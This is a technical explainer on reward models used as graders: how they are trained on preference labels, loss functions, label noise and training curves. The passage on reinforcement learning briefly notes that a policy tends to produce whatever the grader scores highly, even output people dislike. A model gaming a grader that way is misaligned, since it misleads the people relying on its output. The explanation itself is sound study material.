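# Reward models as graders: how they are trained on preference labels, what their training curves show, and where they disagree with people

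## What a reward model is and what labels it learns from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assesses the quality of a response to a prompt. Reward models for text are usually large language models that developers have trained further on preference data, or records of which of two responses someone judged better. They came into use through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training in which a chatbot learns to produce responses that people like. This stage requires scoring far more responses than people could read, so a reward model trained on a sample of human judgements scores them instead. A reward model is a grader when developers use its judgements to score or select other models' outputs, or to train those models.

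Some tasks don't need a reward model. A short program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the tests that come with a coding exercise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing interest in training language models on such checks. Readers of a story care a great deal about its creativity, pace and plot, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that these qualities are hard to verify.

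### One prompt, two responses, three graders

In this example, a user asks for a two-sentence note to a neighbour whose dog has died. Response A is two plain, warm sentences. Response B is six sentences long and ends by suggesting a new puppy. The table shows invented examples of what three kinds of grader might return for these responses.

| Grader | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
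| Pointwise scalar model | The prompt with A; separately, the prompt with B | 1.4 for A, −0.6 for B |
| Pointwise generative model | The prompt with A; separately, the prompt with B | For A, a short critique and then 8 out of 10; for B, a critique that objects to the length and the puppy, and then 3.5 out of 10 |
| Pairwise generative judge | The prompt with A and B together | A comparison of the two, and then the verdict that A is better |

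A pointwise grader evaluates each response on its own, while a pairwise grader compares two responses and picks one. Graders also differ in the form of their output, which is only a number for a scalar model and text for a generative model.

A developer makes a scalar reward model by replacing a language model's output layer. The original layer assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new layer returns a single number. In the models that Wang and colleagues trained, the new layer computes this number from the network's internal representation of the response's last token, by which point the network has processed the whole text. The number has no unit or fixed range, so a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores.

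A generative reward model keeps its original output layer and writes its judgement as text. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe this output as a critique *c* followed by a score *s*. Its probability is the probability of the critique given the prompt and response, times the probability of the score given the prompt, response and critique. The score therefore depends on the critique, and because the model samples its text, a second run on the same response may give a different score. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a grader that first writes criteria from the prompt alone, then analyses the response against them, and then gives a score from 0 to 10 in half points. They tried finer steps, such as tenths, and found that the scores often did not match the evidence in the analysis. The drawback of a coarse scale is that two different responses can easily get the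 same score, which rarely happens with a scalar model.

Pairwise judges output a verdict on which of two responses is better. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one that outputs a rationale and the better answer in two labelled fields. Scalar models can also be pairwise, giving one number for the two responses together, though it is not obvious that this helps. When Ye and colleagues trained pairwise and single-response scalar models on the same data, their accuracy differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points in text creation, mathematics or code. Song and colleagues do say that pairwise generative judges pick up fine differences. A pairwise judge's verdict can depend on which response comes first, so developers commonly shuffle the order or train on both orders.

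A scalar model uses about as much computation as producing one token, while a generative model may produce hundreds of tokens to write its critique. Wang and colleagues put the difference at more than a hundredfold for a single judgement. However, a person can read the critique and see what the score is based on.

### What graders are for

The simplest use is best-of-N. A language model writes N responses to one prompt, the grader scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues test graders on a version of this task, with 2,555 prompts and 32 sampled responses to each.

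Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which is called the *policy* in this role. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, called rollouts, and the grader scores them. Suppose four rollouts score 1.4, 0.2, −0.6 and −1.0, with an average of zero. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that the two responses above the average become more likely and the two below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from it. The process then repeats with new prompts and the slightly changed policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, is based on this use of the group's own average as the baseline. No person judges the responses during this loop, so the policy will tend to produce more of whatever the grader scores highly, including things that people would not have liked.

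Developers also use graders to sort training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, had more machine-written preference pairs than they wanted, so they ranked them by their scores from ArmoRM, an earlier open reward model. They kept the top 30% of the mathematics and code pairs and the top 10% of the rest. Developers also use graders to evaluate which of several finished models writes better responses. This can require few judgements, so the compute a generative grader needs matters less.

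In all of these uses, a separate score for each response is convenient. A pointwise grader makes *n* judgements for *n* responses, while comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2: 28 comparisons for 8 responses, 496 for 32. If each comparison takes a few hundred tokens of written reasoning and the training run has many thousands of prompts, this difference determines what is practical. Pairwise comparisons also produce a list of wins and losses, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, so Hu and colleagues note that one often has to run a rating algorithm such as Elo as well. Song and colleagues mention two methods that need fewer comparisons. A knockout tournament needs roughly *n* log *n*, and comparing every response with a single reference needs about *n*. They add that nobody has explicitly measured how much accuracy may be lost through the approximation.

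Another option is to show the grader the whole set of responses at once and ask it to score each one. A response's score can change with the other responses in the set, so scores from different sets are hard to compare.

### The kinds of label

A grader can only learn a standard that its labels contain, and the labels come in several forms.

The simplest label is a binary choice, in which an annotator marks one of two responses as better. A prompt with two responses and such a label is a preference pair. The preferred response is called *chosen* and the other *rejected*. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is. The HelpSteer series, from the chip company NVIDIA, uses six grades, in which either response can be "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) left out a tie option in *HelpSteer2-Preference* so that annotators would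 look harder at small differences. A separate option covers cases in which neither response is valid.

An absolute rating gives one response a mark without reference to another. HelpSteer2 has five-point ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Some preference labels come from forum votes, which were not collected for training. On a question-and-answer site such as Stack Exchange, readers vote answers up or down, and a developer can pair two answers to the same question and treat the one with more votes as chosen. Such pairs are plentiful. According to Liu and colleagues, the reward models for Meta's Llama 2 learned from about 1.5 million public preference pairs, a substantial part of them from Stack Exchange. But a vote count also reflects how early an answer appeared and how many people saw it, and people wrote these answers, while the reward model will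 have to judge answers written by language models.

Finally, another model can write the labels, as GPT-4 did for the datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar. Wang and colleagues object that a grader trained this way learns the labelling model's mistakes. They cite GPT-4's accuracy of 86.0% on RewardBench, an early test made of labelled preference pairs. That is well below the accuracy of the best reward models trained on good human labels. GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it.

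### How the main datasets came about

HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 preference pairs with human labels. Wang and colleagues took the prompts from two collections of real conversations with chatbots, ShareGPT and WildChat-1M, and used 17 language models to write the responses, with two different models answering each prompt. Nearly half the pairs are general requests. The rest cover science and engineering, code in 14 programming languages, and conversations in 13 natural languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions labeled the pairs. They needed a relevant degree to judge the science pairs, work experience to judge code, and fluency to judge the other languages. Three to five people judged each pair independently and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could search the internet but not use language models.

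The team then dropped every pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgements closest to one another. They dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two grades, and otherwise averaged the three judgements. The public release includes pairs whose average rounds to zero, but the team did not use them for training.

The instructions given to annotators affect their labels. Wang and colleagues told the code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained on the code portion alone reached only 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, a test in which only correctness counts and guessing gives 50%. The vendor may also affect the labels. Scale AI's annotators labelled the general, science and code portions, and their judgements cluster at "better", in one direction or the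 other. Judgements from Translated, which handled the multilingual portion, cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that one firm may have trained its annotators to give firmer verdicts, though easier prompts in the multilingual portion could have had the same effect.

Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K was assembled from existing public data, and most of its labels came from models rather than people. Of its 81,973 pairs, 59,539 (about 73%) come from the Magpie collections, in which a language model wrote both the prompts and the responses. An earlier reward model, ArmoRM, scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest and lowest scoring became the chosen and rejected responses. GPT-4 supplied another 10% of the labels. The remaining 17% rest on human annotation, but nearly half of those come from a safety dataset in which a rule turns the annotations into preferences, favoring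 refusal if the prompt is harmful and compliance if it is benign. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often gave higher scores to responses from an 8-billion-parameter model than to those from 70-billion-parameter models. They took this for a bias in ArmoRM and manually subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores. If nobody notices such a bias, the next reward model can learn it from the labels.

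For the far larger successor, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same group gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People labelled a small "gold" set under a strict protocol that let them use search engines and language models but left the final judgement to them. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set, using similar gold examples and their human labels as a guide for each pair. Over eight rounds, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the silver labels, looked for gold pairs that it got wrong, and sent more pairs of that kind for labelling. This stage produced about one million pairs. Reward models and language models then filtered the remaining millions without human involvement.

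The annotators for Chatbot Arena, a free website that opened in April 2023, are its users. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that by January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, with 77% of the conversations in English. The public log of August 2024 lists 1,799,991 votes but omits the text of the conversations, which a grader needs for training. Smaller releases include the text, such as the 140,000 conversations that came with LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Arena votes are valuable mainly because they come from people with real questions of their own, but each comparison gets only one vote, from a person who follows no guidelines.

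### How far annotators agree

If two careful people often disagree about a pair, no grader can match both of them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives the usual measure of agreement, which is the probability that two different, randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary voters on Chatbot Arena agreed with experts in 72% to 83% of cases. Experts agreed with each other in 79.4% of cases in one set of comparisons and 89.8% in another. Agreement was lower in *VisionArena* (2024), which covers a sister platform for models that read images. Three doctoral students served as the experts and labeled 100 comparisons. Excluding ties, users agreed with them 72% of the time, and they agreed with each other 77% of the time. Including ties, agreement fell to 56% and 59%. When people prefer one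 of two answers, they mostly prefer the same one, but they often disagree about whether either is better.

The HelpSteer datasets come with a different statistic, quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so "much better" against "much worse" counts far more than two slight preferences in opposite directions. HelpSteer3-Preference has a high kappa of 0.890, but this was measured after cleaning, which can raise kappa considerably. In its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw judgements had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest judgements for each pair, and discarding pairs where those three still lay too far apart, raised it to 0.843. Leaving out pairs with an average of zero then raised it to 0.878.

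In an example from Wang and colleagues, four annotators give a pair −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour Response 1. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four grades, so the pair is dropped. If three annotators give −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to zero and the pair is also left out of training. The limit on spread removed about 10% of the pairs, and 22% of the samples had an average of zero. Removing these pairs is sensible because contradictory labels add noise to training. But the high kappa measures how well the procedure removes disagreement, and the raw value of 0.489 is the better guide to how much people agree about the direction and strength of a preference. The cleaned pairs also include fewer of the close calls that a grader trained on them will have to score in use.

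### Why comparisons and not ratings

Most public data consist of comparisons rather than scored responses, even though a pointwise grader has to give each response a score. Cost is part of the reason. Song and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both start from the premise that ratings of single responses are more expensive to collect at scale. Before people can rate, someone has to write down what a 3 means and train everyone to use it the same way, whereas an Arena visitor can say which answer is better without training. The saving is smaller for a project like HelpSteer3-Preference, which uses several annotators and collects written reasons for every pair.

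The stronger argument for comparisons is consistency. Chiang and colleagues chose them for Chatbot Arena because they saw no way to make a crowd follow one grading rubric. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues thought scoring single responses was more effective for language models, but they gave it up because they could not enforce a shared standard across human and machine annotators.

The standards people apply when they rate answers also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose within individual voters, as far as network addresses can identify them. In 2024 the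 rise was 1.91 points a month, yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People had become harder to please but still preferred the same answers, so an absolute rating from 2023 is not equivalent to one from 2024. "Both are bad" is a crude rating with a single threshold, so the result does not show how fast ratings on a five-point scale would drift.

Comparisons also capture differences that a coarse rating scale misses. HelpSteer2's annotators rated two responses and then compared them, so both kinds of label cover the same responses. The preferences were closely correlated with the differences in helpfulness ratings (0.90). But annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

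A comparison doesn't show how good either response is. The better of two terrible responses gets the same label as the better of two excellent ones, which is why both Arena and HelpSteer have a button for rejecting the pair. Comparisons can also be biased. HelpSteer2's annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of cases and Response 1 in 36.5%, perhaps because they read Response 2 last or because stronger models had written more of the second responses.

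### From choices to scores

What remains is to get from choices between two responses to a score for each. The standard bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden score and that the difference between two scores fixes how likely people are to prefer one item to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

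The sigmoid, or logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Applied to the gap between two scores, it gives 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for 1, 88% for 2, and 98% for 4. In the condolence note example, the scalar model's scores of 1.4 and −0.6 differ by 2, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. The gap can also be calculated from the probability. If three in four people would choose A, the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

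Chatbot Arena uses the formula to rank models, giving each model one score. A reward model has to score any response to any prompt, including ones it has never seen. Training adjusts its weights so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices in the data.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons don't determine where zero should be, and a positive score doesn't mean a response is good. The formula also doesn't allow for ties, which is one reason dataset builders drop undecided pairs before training. Because each response gets a single score, the formula implies that if A is likely to beat B and B is likely to beat C, then A is even more likely to beat C. For example, if A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, each has a 73% chance of beating the next, and A has an 88%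 chance of beating C. A crowd's choices need not follow this rule, especially when different groups want different things.

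## Training a scalar reward model on comparisons and ratings

### One training step

A training step starts with a preference pair, such as the condolence prompt with response A labelled as chosen and response B as rejected. The language model processes the prompt and A together and produces a hidden state for the last token, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The output layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give A's score. The same network then scores the prompt with B.

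Suppose that early in training A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.69 that a person prefers A. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log sigmoid(score chosen − score rejected) = −log 0.69 = 0.37

The loss approaches 0 as the model's probability for the labelled choice approaches 1, and it has no upper limit. Minimising the total loss over a dataset is the same as finding the weights that make the annotators' choices most probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows this by taking the logarithm of the product of all the probabilities.

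The next step is to calculate how the loss responds to a small change in each score. For the chosen response the slope is −(1 − 0.69) = −0.31, and for the rejected response it is +0.31. Raising A's score and lowering B's therefore reduce the loss equally fast. The factor 1 − sigmoid(gap) determines how strongly a pair influences the update:

| Score gap | Probability of the labelled choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
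|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this weighting implicit hard-example mining, because pairs that the model already separates widely have almost no effect. It describes the weight as largest for pairs with similar scores, but pairs that the model ranks opposite to their label get even more. This helps correct the model's mistakes, but it also gives a wrong label nearly the maximum influence.

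Training changes the two scores by updating the network's weights, which both scores depend on. The change to the output layer's weights is proportional to 0.31 times the difference between the two responses' hidden states. Anything the hidden states have in common therefore cancels out, and the network learns from what distinguishes the responses.

Each update averages over many pairs. Meta used 512 pairs per update for the reward models in *Llama 2* (2023). For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it put each prompt and all its responses into a single row of text, with the responses in random order. This only approximates scoring them separately, but it made training more efficient without a loss of accuracy. Some prompts had three responses because annotators had also edited the chosen response to improve it. The edited response was ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected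 one last.

The output layer usually starts with random weights, while the rest of the network comes from an existing language model. Meta started its Llama 2 reward models from chat models to give both the same knowledge, reasoning that a mismatch could lead the reward model to give higher scores to made-up claims. For Llama 3, it started from the pre-trained model instead. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B was a better starting point than the pre-trained version.

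A reward model needs pairs of responses only during training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a developer can therefore swap one ranking loss for another without changing how the trained model is used.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an equivalent form of the formula in which each response has a positive strength, equal to *e* raised to its score, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength. A and B have strengths of 3.32 and 1.49, so A's chance of winning is 69%. Adding a constant to both scores multiplies both strengths by the same number, so their shares don't change.

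The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write it as C(x), where x is the prompt. Two reward models that differ only by C(x) have exactly the same loss on any set of preference pairs. A model could therefore score answers to the condolence prompt around 100 and answers to a cooking question around 0 without fitting the data any worse. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that more comparisons don't remove this ambiguity, because the estimated scores converge to the true ones only up to an additive constant.

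Scores can therefore fall in any range. The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on the responses in RewardBench, so a good answer could score −5. Wang and colleagues advise interpreting such scores only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt.

The undetermined level of a prompt's scores doesn't affect best-of-N or GRPO, which compare only responses to the same prompt. It matters when a developer discards all training examples below a fixed score, compares average scores on two sets of prompts, or combines several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine five reward models, for example by taking the median of their scores. If each model adds its own constant to the scores for a prompt, the median mostly reflects those constants.

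Their remedy was to add a penalty that pulls the two scores of each pair towards opposite sides of zero:

loss = −log sigmoid(score chosen − score rejected) + η × (score chosen + score rejected)²

Here η is a small positive number. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 add up to 1.6, so the penalty is 2.56η. Scores of 0.4 and −0.4 have the same gap and no penalty. (The paper prints the term with a plus sign in a quantity to be maximised, which would reward large sums, but its text makes clear that the aim is to bring the sum to zero.)

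*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same loss to train a grader of mathematical reasoning, and says the penalty separates good and bad solutions more clearly. The penalty doesn't favour a wider gap within a pair. It can improve separation when scores from many prompts are pooled, because differences between the prompts' constants no longer obscure it. A simpler form of centring, listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, subtracts a running mean from the scores, which removes a constant common to all prompts but leaves the differences between prompts.

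Centring solves only part of the problem. It puts the average score of every training pair near zero, whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible. A positive score then means roughly that a response is better than the usual alternatives to that prompt in the training data, which may all have been bad.

### Learning from single responses

Ratings do fix the level of the scores. A regression model learns to predict the rating itself, and its loss is the squared error, averaged over the responses:

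loss = (score − rating)²

If the model predicts 3.2 for a response that annotators rated 4, the squared-error loss is 0.64. If the model's predictions were all 10 points higher, the loss on this response would be about 85. Wang and colleagues trained one such model to predict all five HelpSteer2 attributes and another to predict only helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer using the helpfulness-only model does not need to decide how to weigh helpfulness against other attributes, such as verbosity. The predictions mostly stay within the range of the ratings, where 4 means perfectly helpful and 3 mostly helpful, so a developer can filter data with a fixed threshold.

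The drawback of regression is that the model learns from ratings, which have shifting standards and coarse steps. Squared error also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, though annotators may not. The choice between regression and Bradley-Terry models seems to matter little for accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds on the same responses, the best model of each kind was about equally accurate.

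They also combined the two methods by training a model first on helpfulness ratings, which run from 0 to 4, and then on comparisons. This produced the model whose scores ran from −33.5 to 2.65, so the scores did not stay within the rating scale. Part of the drift may come from a last step called ExPO, which extrapolates the change in weights between the regression model and the final one.

Other labels for single responses are simple yes-or-no events. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained graders for its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its main grader uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on annotators' comparisons. Smaller models predict whether a user will do something after a response, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. Their loss is

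loss = −[s log sigmoid(u) + (1 − s) log(1 − sigmoid(u))]

where u is the model's output and s is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The sigmoid applies to a single output here, so the output does have an absolute meaning: 0 stands for a 50% chance. But it is the chance of a click or a reply, which is not the same as quality. Nie and colleagues found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They kept the comparison model as the main reward and ended up using only two of the signals, to select training examples.

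### Using the strength of a preference

The plain Bradley-Terry loss treats a narrow win and a landslide alike. If annotators have also graded the strength of their preference, the loss can include a margin *m* that grows with it:

loss = −log sigmoid(score gap − m)

The loss can include a margin *m*, which is subtracted from the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses and is larger when the annotator's preference is stronger. Meta used a margin for Llama 2, whose annotators chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better/unsure". In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, *m* is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". For a pair with a reward gap of 0.8, the loss without a margin is 0.37 and the gradient weight is 0.31. With the label "much better", the loss rises to −log sigmoid(0.8 − 3) = 2.31 and the weight to 0.90. With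 "slightly better", the loss is 0.80 and the weight is 0.55.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) justify this formula in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. They made the argument for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it also applies to reward models. Suppose a person's impression of a response is its score plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a slightly lopsided bell curve. The probability that the impression of A exceeds that of B is then exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, and the probability that it does so by more than *m* is sigmoid(gap − *m*). Minimising the margin loss therefore maximises the probability of a win by more than *m*.

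The margin *m* is hard to choose because the labels don't determine how many points "much better" is worth. Amini and colleagues multiply the offset by an adjustable coefficient, as does the general formula in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025). Margins also change what the scores mean. In the plain model, a gap of 3 already means a 95% chance of winning. Training with a margin of 3 keeps pushing the gap well beyond that, so sigmoid(gap) will tend to overstate how often people agree.

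Wang and colleagues introduced an alternative that moves *m* outside the logarithm:

loss = −m × log sigmoid(score gap)

The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data, and it does not require any particular gap. Once the gap for such a pair reaches 4, the gradient weight is 0.05 under the scaled loss but still 0.27 under the margin loss.

The evidence for margins is mixed. Meta found that they improved the accuracy of the Llama 2 helpfulness model, especially on pairs with a clear difference, but dropped them for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as the data grew. Wang and colleagues, with fewer than 7,000 training pairs, found the scaled loss more accurate than both the margin loss and the plain one, and used it again for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The strength labels do seem to contain useful information, at least in a small dataset, but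 a margin may not be the best way to use it.

### Soft labels and label smoothing

A preference pair normally has a hard label, which treats the annotators' choice as certain. A soft label instead gives a probability *t* that the chosen response is better. It might come from the share of annotators who chose it, from the strength of their preference, or from another model's estimate. The loss, known as cross-entropy, weighs both possible outcomes:

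loss = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)], where p = sigmoid(score gap)

With *t* = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With *t* = 0.75 and the gap of 0.8 from the example, the loss is 0.57 and the gradient weight is *t* − *p* = 0.06, so the model's prediction is already close to the target. At a gap of 3, the weight is −0.20, so training narrows the gap.

Widening the gap between the two scores always reduces the loss on a hard-labelled pair, so a large network that can memorise the pair may keep widening it, even if a different annotator would have chosen the other response. With a soft label *t*, the loss is lowest at a finite gap, log(*t*/(1 − *t*)), which is 1.1 for *t* = 0.75. Soft labels can also represent ties, because the loss for *t* = 0.5 is lowest when the two scores are equal. This lets a developer train on tied pairs that would otherwise go unused.

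Label smoothing is a cruder version for data without information about certainty. It uses the same *t* for every pair, for example 0.9, so the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by 2.2. This limits overconfidence, but equally for obvious and contested choices. It also gives little protection against wrong labels. If the model scores the truly better response 3 points higher and the label is reversed, smoothing reduces the pair's gradient weight only from 0.95 to 0.85.

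### Correcting or discarding wrong labels

A reward model can still learn from labels that contain many random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the graded labels of HelpSteer2 averaged 84.3% on RewardBench. The average fell to 75.7% when half of the labels were replaced with random ones, and to 53.2%, near chance, when all of them were. Random labels favour either response about equally often, so their effects largely cancel out across a dataset, unlike those of errors that always favour the same kind of response.

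If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, the loss can correct for it. Suppose a share ε of the labels is reversed at random. Let L be the loss on a pair with its label as given and L′ the loss with the label reversed. The corrected loss is

corrected loss = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

In the example, L is 0.37 and L′ is 1.17. With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is 0.10 if the label is right and 1.44 if it is reversed. Weighted 80 to 20, these average 0.37, which is the loss on the true label. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

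*CleanRM* (2026) develops a more general form of the correction for binary labels, with separate rates for the two directions of error, both estimated for each example. Its proof that the correction is right on average assumes that the true rates are known, which they are not in practice. The correction is also risky with a network large enough to memorise individual pairs, because the subtracted term lets the loss on a single pair fall without limit as the gap widens. With ε = 0.2, the gradient weight never drops below 0.33, whereas for the plain loss it fades to zero.

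A different approach is to find the suspicious labels and leave them out. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, published such a method, SelectiveRM, in May 2026. It works with labels for single responses. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost, and here the method matches labels with predictions:

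1. A language model with fixed weights turns each prompt and response into an embedding *z*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. The reward model predicts a score for every response in the batch.
3. For every label *i* and prediction *j*, the method calculates a cost, ‖z_i − z_j‖² + loss(label i, prediction j). A match is cheap only if the texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.
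4. A solver finds the cheapest way to match a share κ of the total, and leaves the rest unmatched.
5. The reward model's weights change to reduce the prediction losses, each multiplied by the amount matched. Unmatched labels have no effect in that round.

Suppose nine of ten similar condolence notes are labelled good and one is labelled bad by mistake. Once the model predicts "good" for all ten, the bad label disagrees with every nearby prediction, and any prediction of "bad" belongs to a distant text. Standard optimal transport would still have to match the label, but with κ below 1 the solver can leave it unmatched.

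To test the method, Pan and colleagues turned the ratings in three datasets into binary labels and reversed some of the training labels but none of the test labels. They trained a small network on embeddings from an existing reward model. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training and 0.063 with the new method. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the two errors were 0.089 and 0.057. But the best competing methods reached 0.066 on HelpSteer and 0.062 on PKU-SafeRLHF, so most of the improvement doesn't require optimal transport. Comparing meanings also adds little, since a version that discarded labels by their prediction loss alone reached 0.065 on HelpSteer.

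The best value of κ was about one minus the share of wrong labels, which developers usually don't know. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab to estimate this share for public datasets, and got 3.6% for HelpSteer but 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of preference pairs. The second figure is doubtful because they appear to have treated each response as a separate example. They report 321,600 samples, while HH-RLHF has a little over 160,000 pairs. If so, a good response that lost to a better one would look mislabelled.

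The method also assumes, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, that a correct label matches the labels of similar texts more closely than a wrong one does. Randomly reversed labels fit this assumption well. But if annotators consistently overrate long answers, the wrong labels match one another, and the solver may discard the few correct ones.

### Command A's two-stage recipe

Developers can also sort the data by quality and train on the best part last. *Command A* (2025) describes how the AI company Cohere did this for the reward model behind its language model. The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula with soft labels, and Cohere used it for reinforcement learning, evaluation and data filtering.

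| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 4 million lower-quality samples | About 350,000 high-quality samples |
| Source of labels | A group of reward models relabelled all samples | Strength of human preferences, groups of models, or fixed values |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00004 | 0.000003 |

The second stage uses fixed labels of 0.999 for the most trusted pairs and 0.5 for trusted ties. The loss for a label of 0.999 is lowest when the two scores differ by 6.9, so even the most trusted pairs give the model no reason to widen the gap beyond that. When the models' labels contradicted the human annotators' labels, Cohere moved the sample to the first stage.

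The learning rate sets how far the weights move in each update. In the first stage, large batches average out much of the remaining label noise, and the high learning rate lets the model learn quickly from a wide range of material. If the batch sizes count pairs, the first stage takes about 3,900 updates and the second about 22,000, even though the second has less than a tenth of the data. The second stage's highest learning rate is about a thirteenth of the first's, so training on the good labels refines the model in many small steps.

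Cohere limited the first stage to a single pass because its reward models memorised their data and collapsed on a second pass. Splitting the data lets the model train on the trusted labels last without repeating any examples. To save computation, Cohere packed several pairs into each training row and blocked the network from relating one pair to another. It also kept the number of pairs per row as even as possible so that each pair contributed equally to the loss. Its description includes no comparison with single-stage training on the same data, so how much the ordering contributes is unknown.

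## Reading the loss and accuracy curves of a scalar reward model

A developer can often see a problem, such as the collapse of Cohere's reward models, develop in the training logs. The training software calculates the logged metrics on the training pairs at every update and periodically on validation pairs, which the developer keeps out of training.

| Logged quantity | At the start | In a healthy run | Warning sign |
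|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | About 0.693 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Validation loss rises while training loss falls |
| Pairwise accuracy | About 50% | Rises, then levels off | Training accuracy moves far ahead of validation accuracy |
| Mean score gap | About 0 | Grows, then levels off | It keeps growing after validation accuracy has stopped rising |
| Mean score | Arbitrary | Drifts without affecting the loss | A long, steep drift |
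| Spread of scores | Small | Grows along with the gap | A few extreme values |
| Gradient norm | Depends on the model and batch size | Stays within a steady range | Repeated spikes, or a fall to nearly zero |

### What each number measures

An untrained model gives the two responses in a pair nearly the same score, so the loss starts at −log 0.5 = 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. A different starting value usually indicates a mistake in the setup. For example, if the output layer's initial weights are so large that the two scores differ by 2 points in a random direction, the loss starts at 1.13. If the loss drops sharply within the first few updates, the text may reveal which response was preferred, for example because a formatting error has cut off the end of every rejected response.

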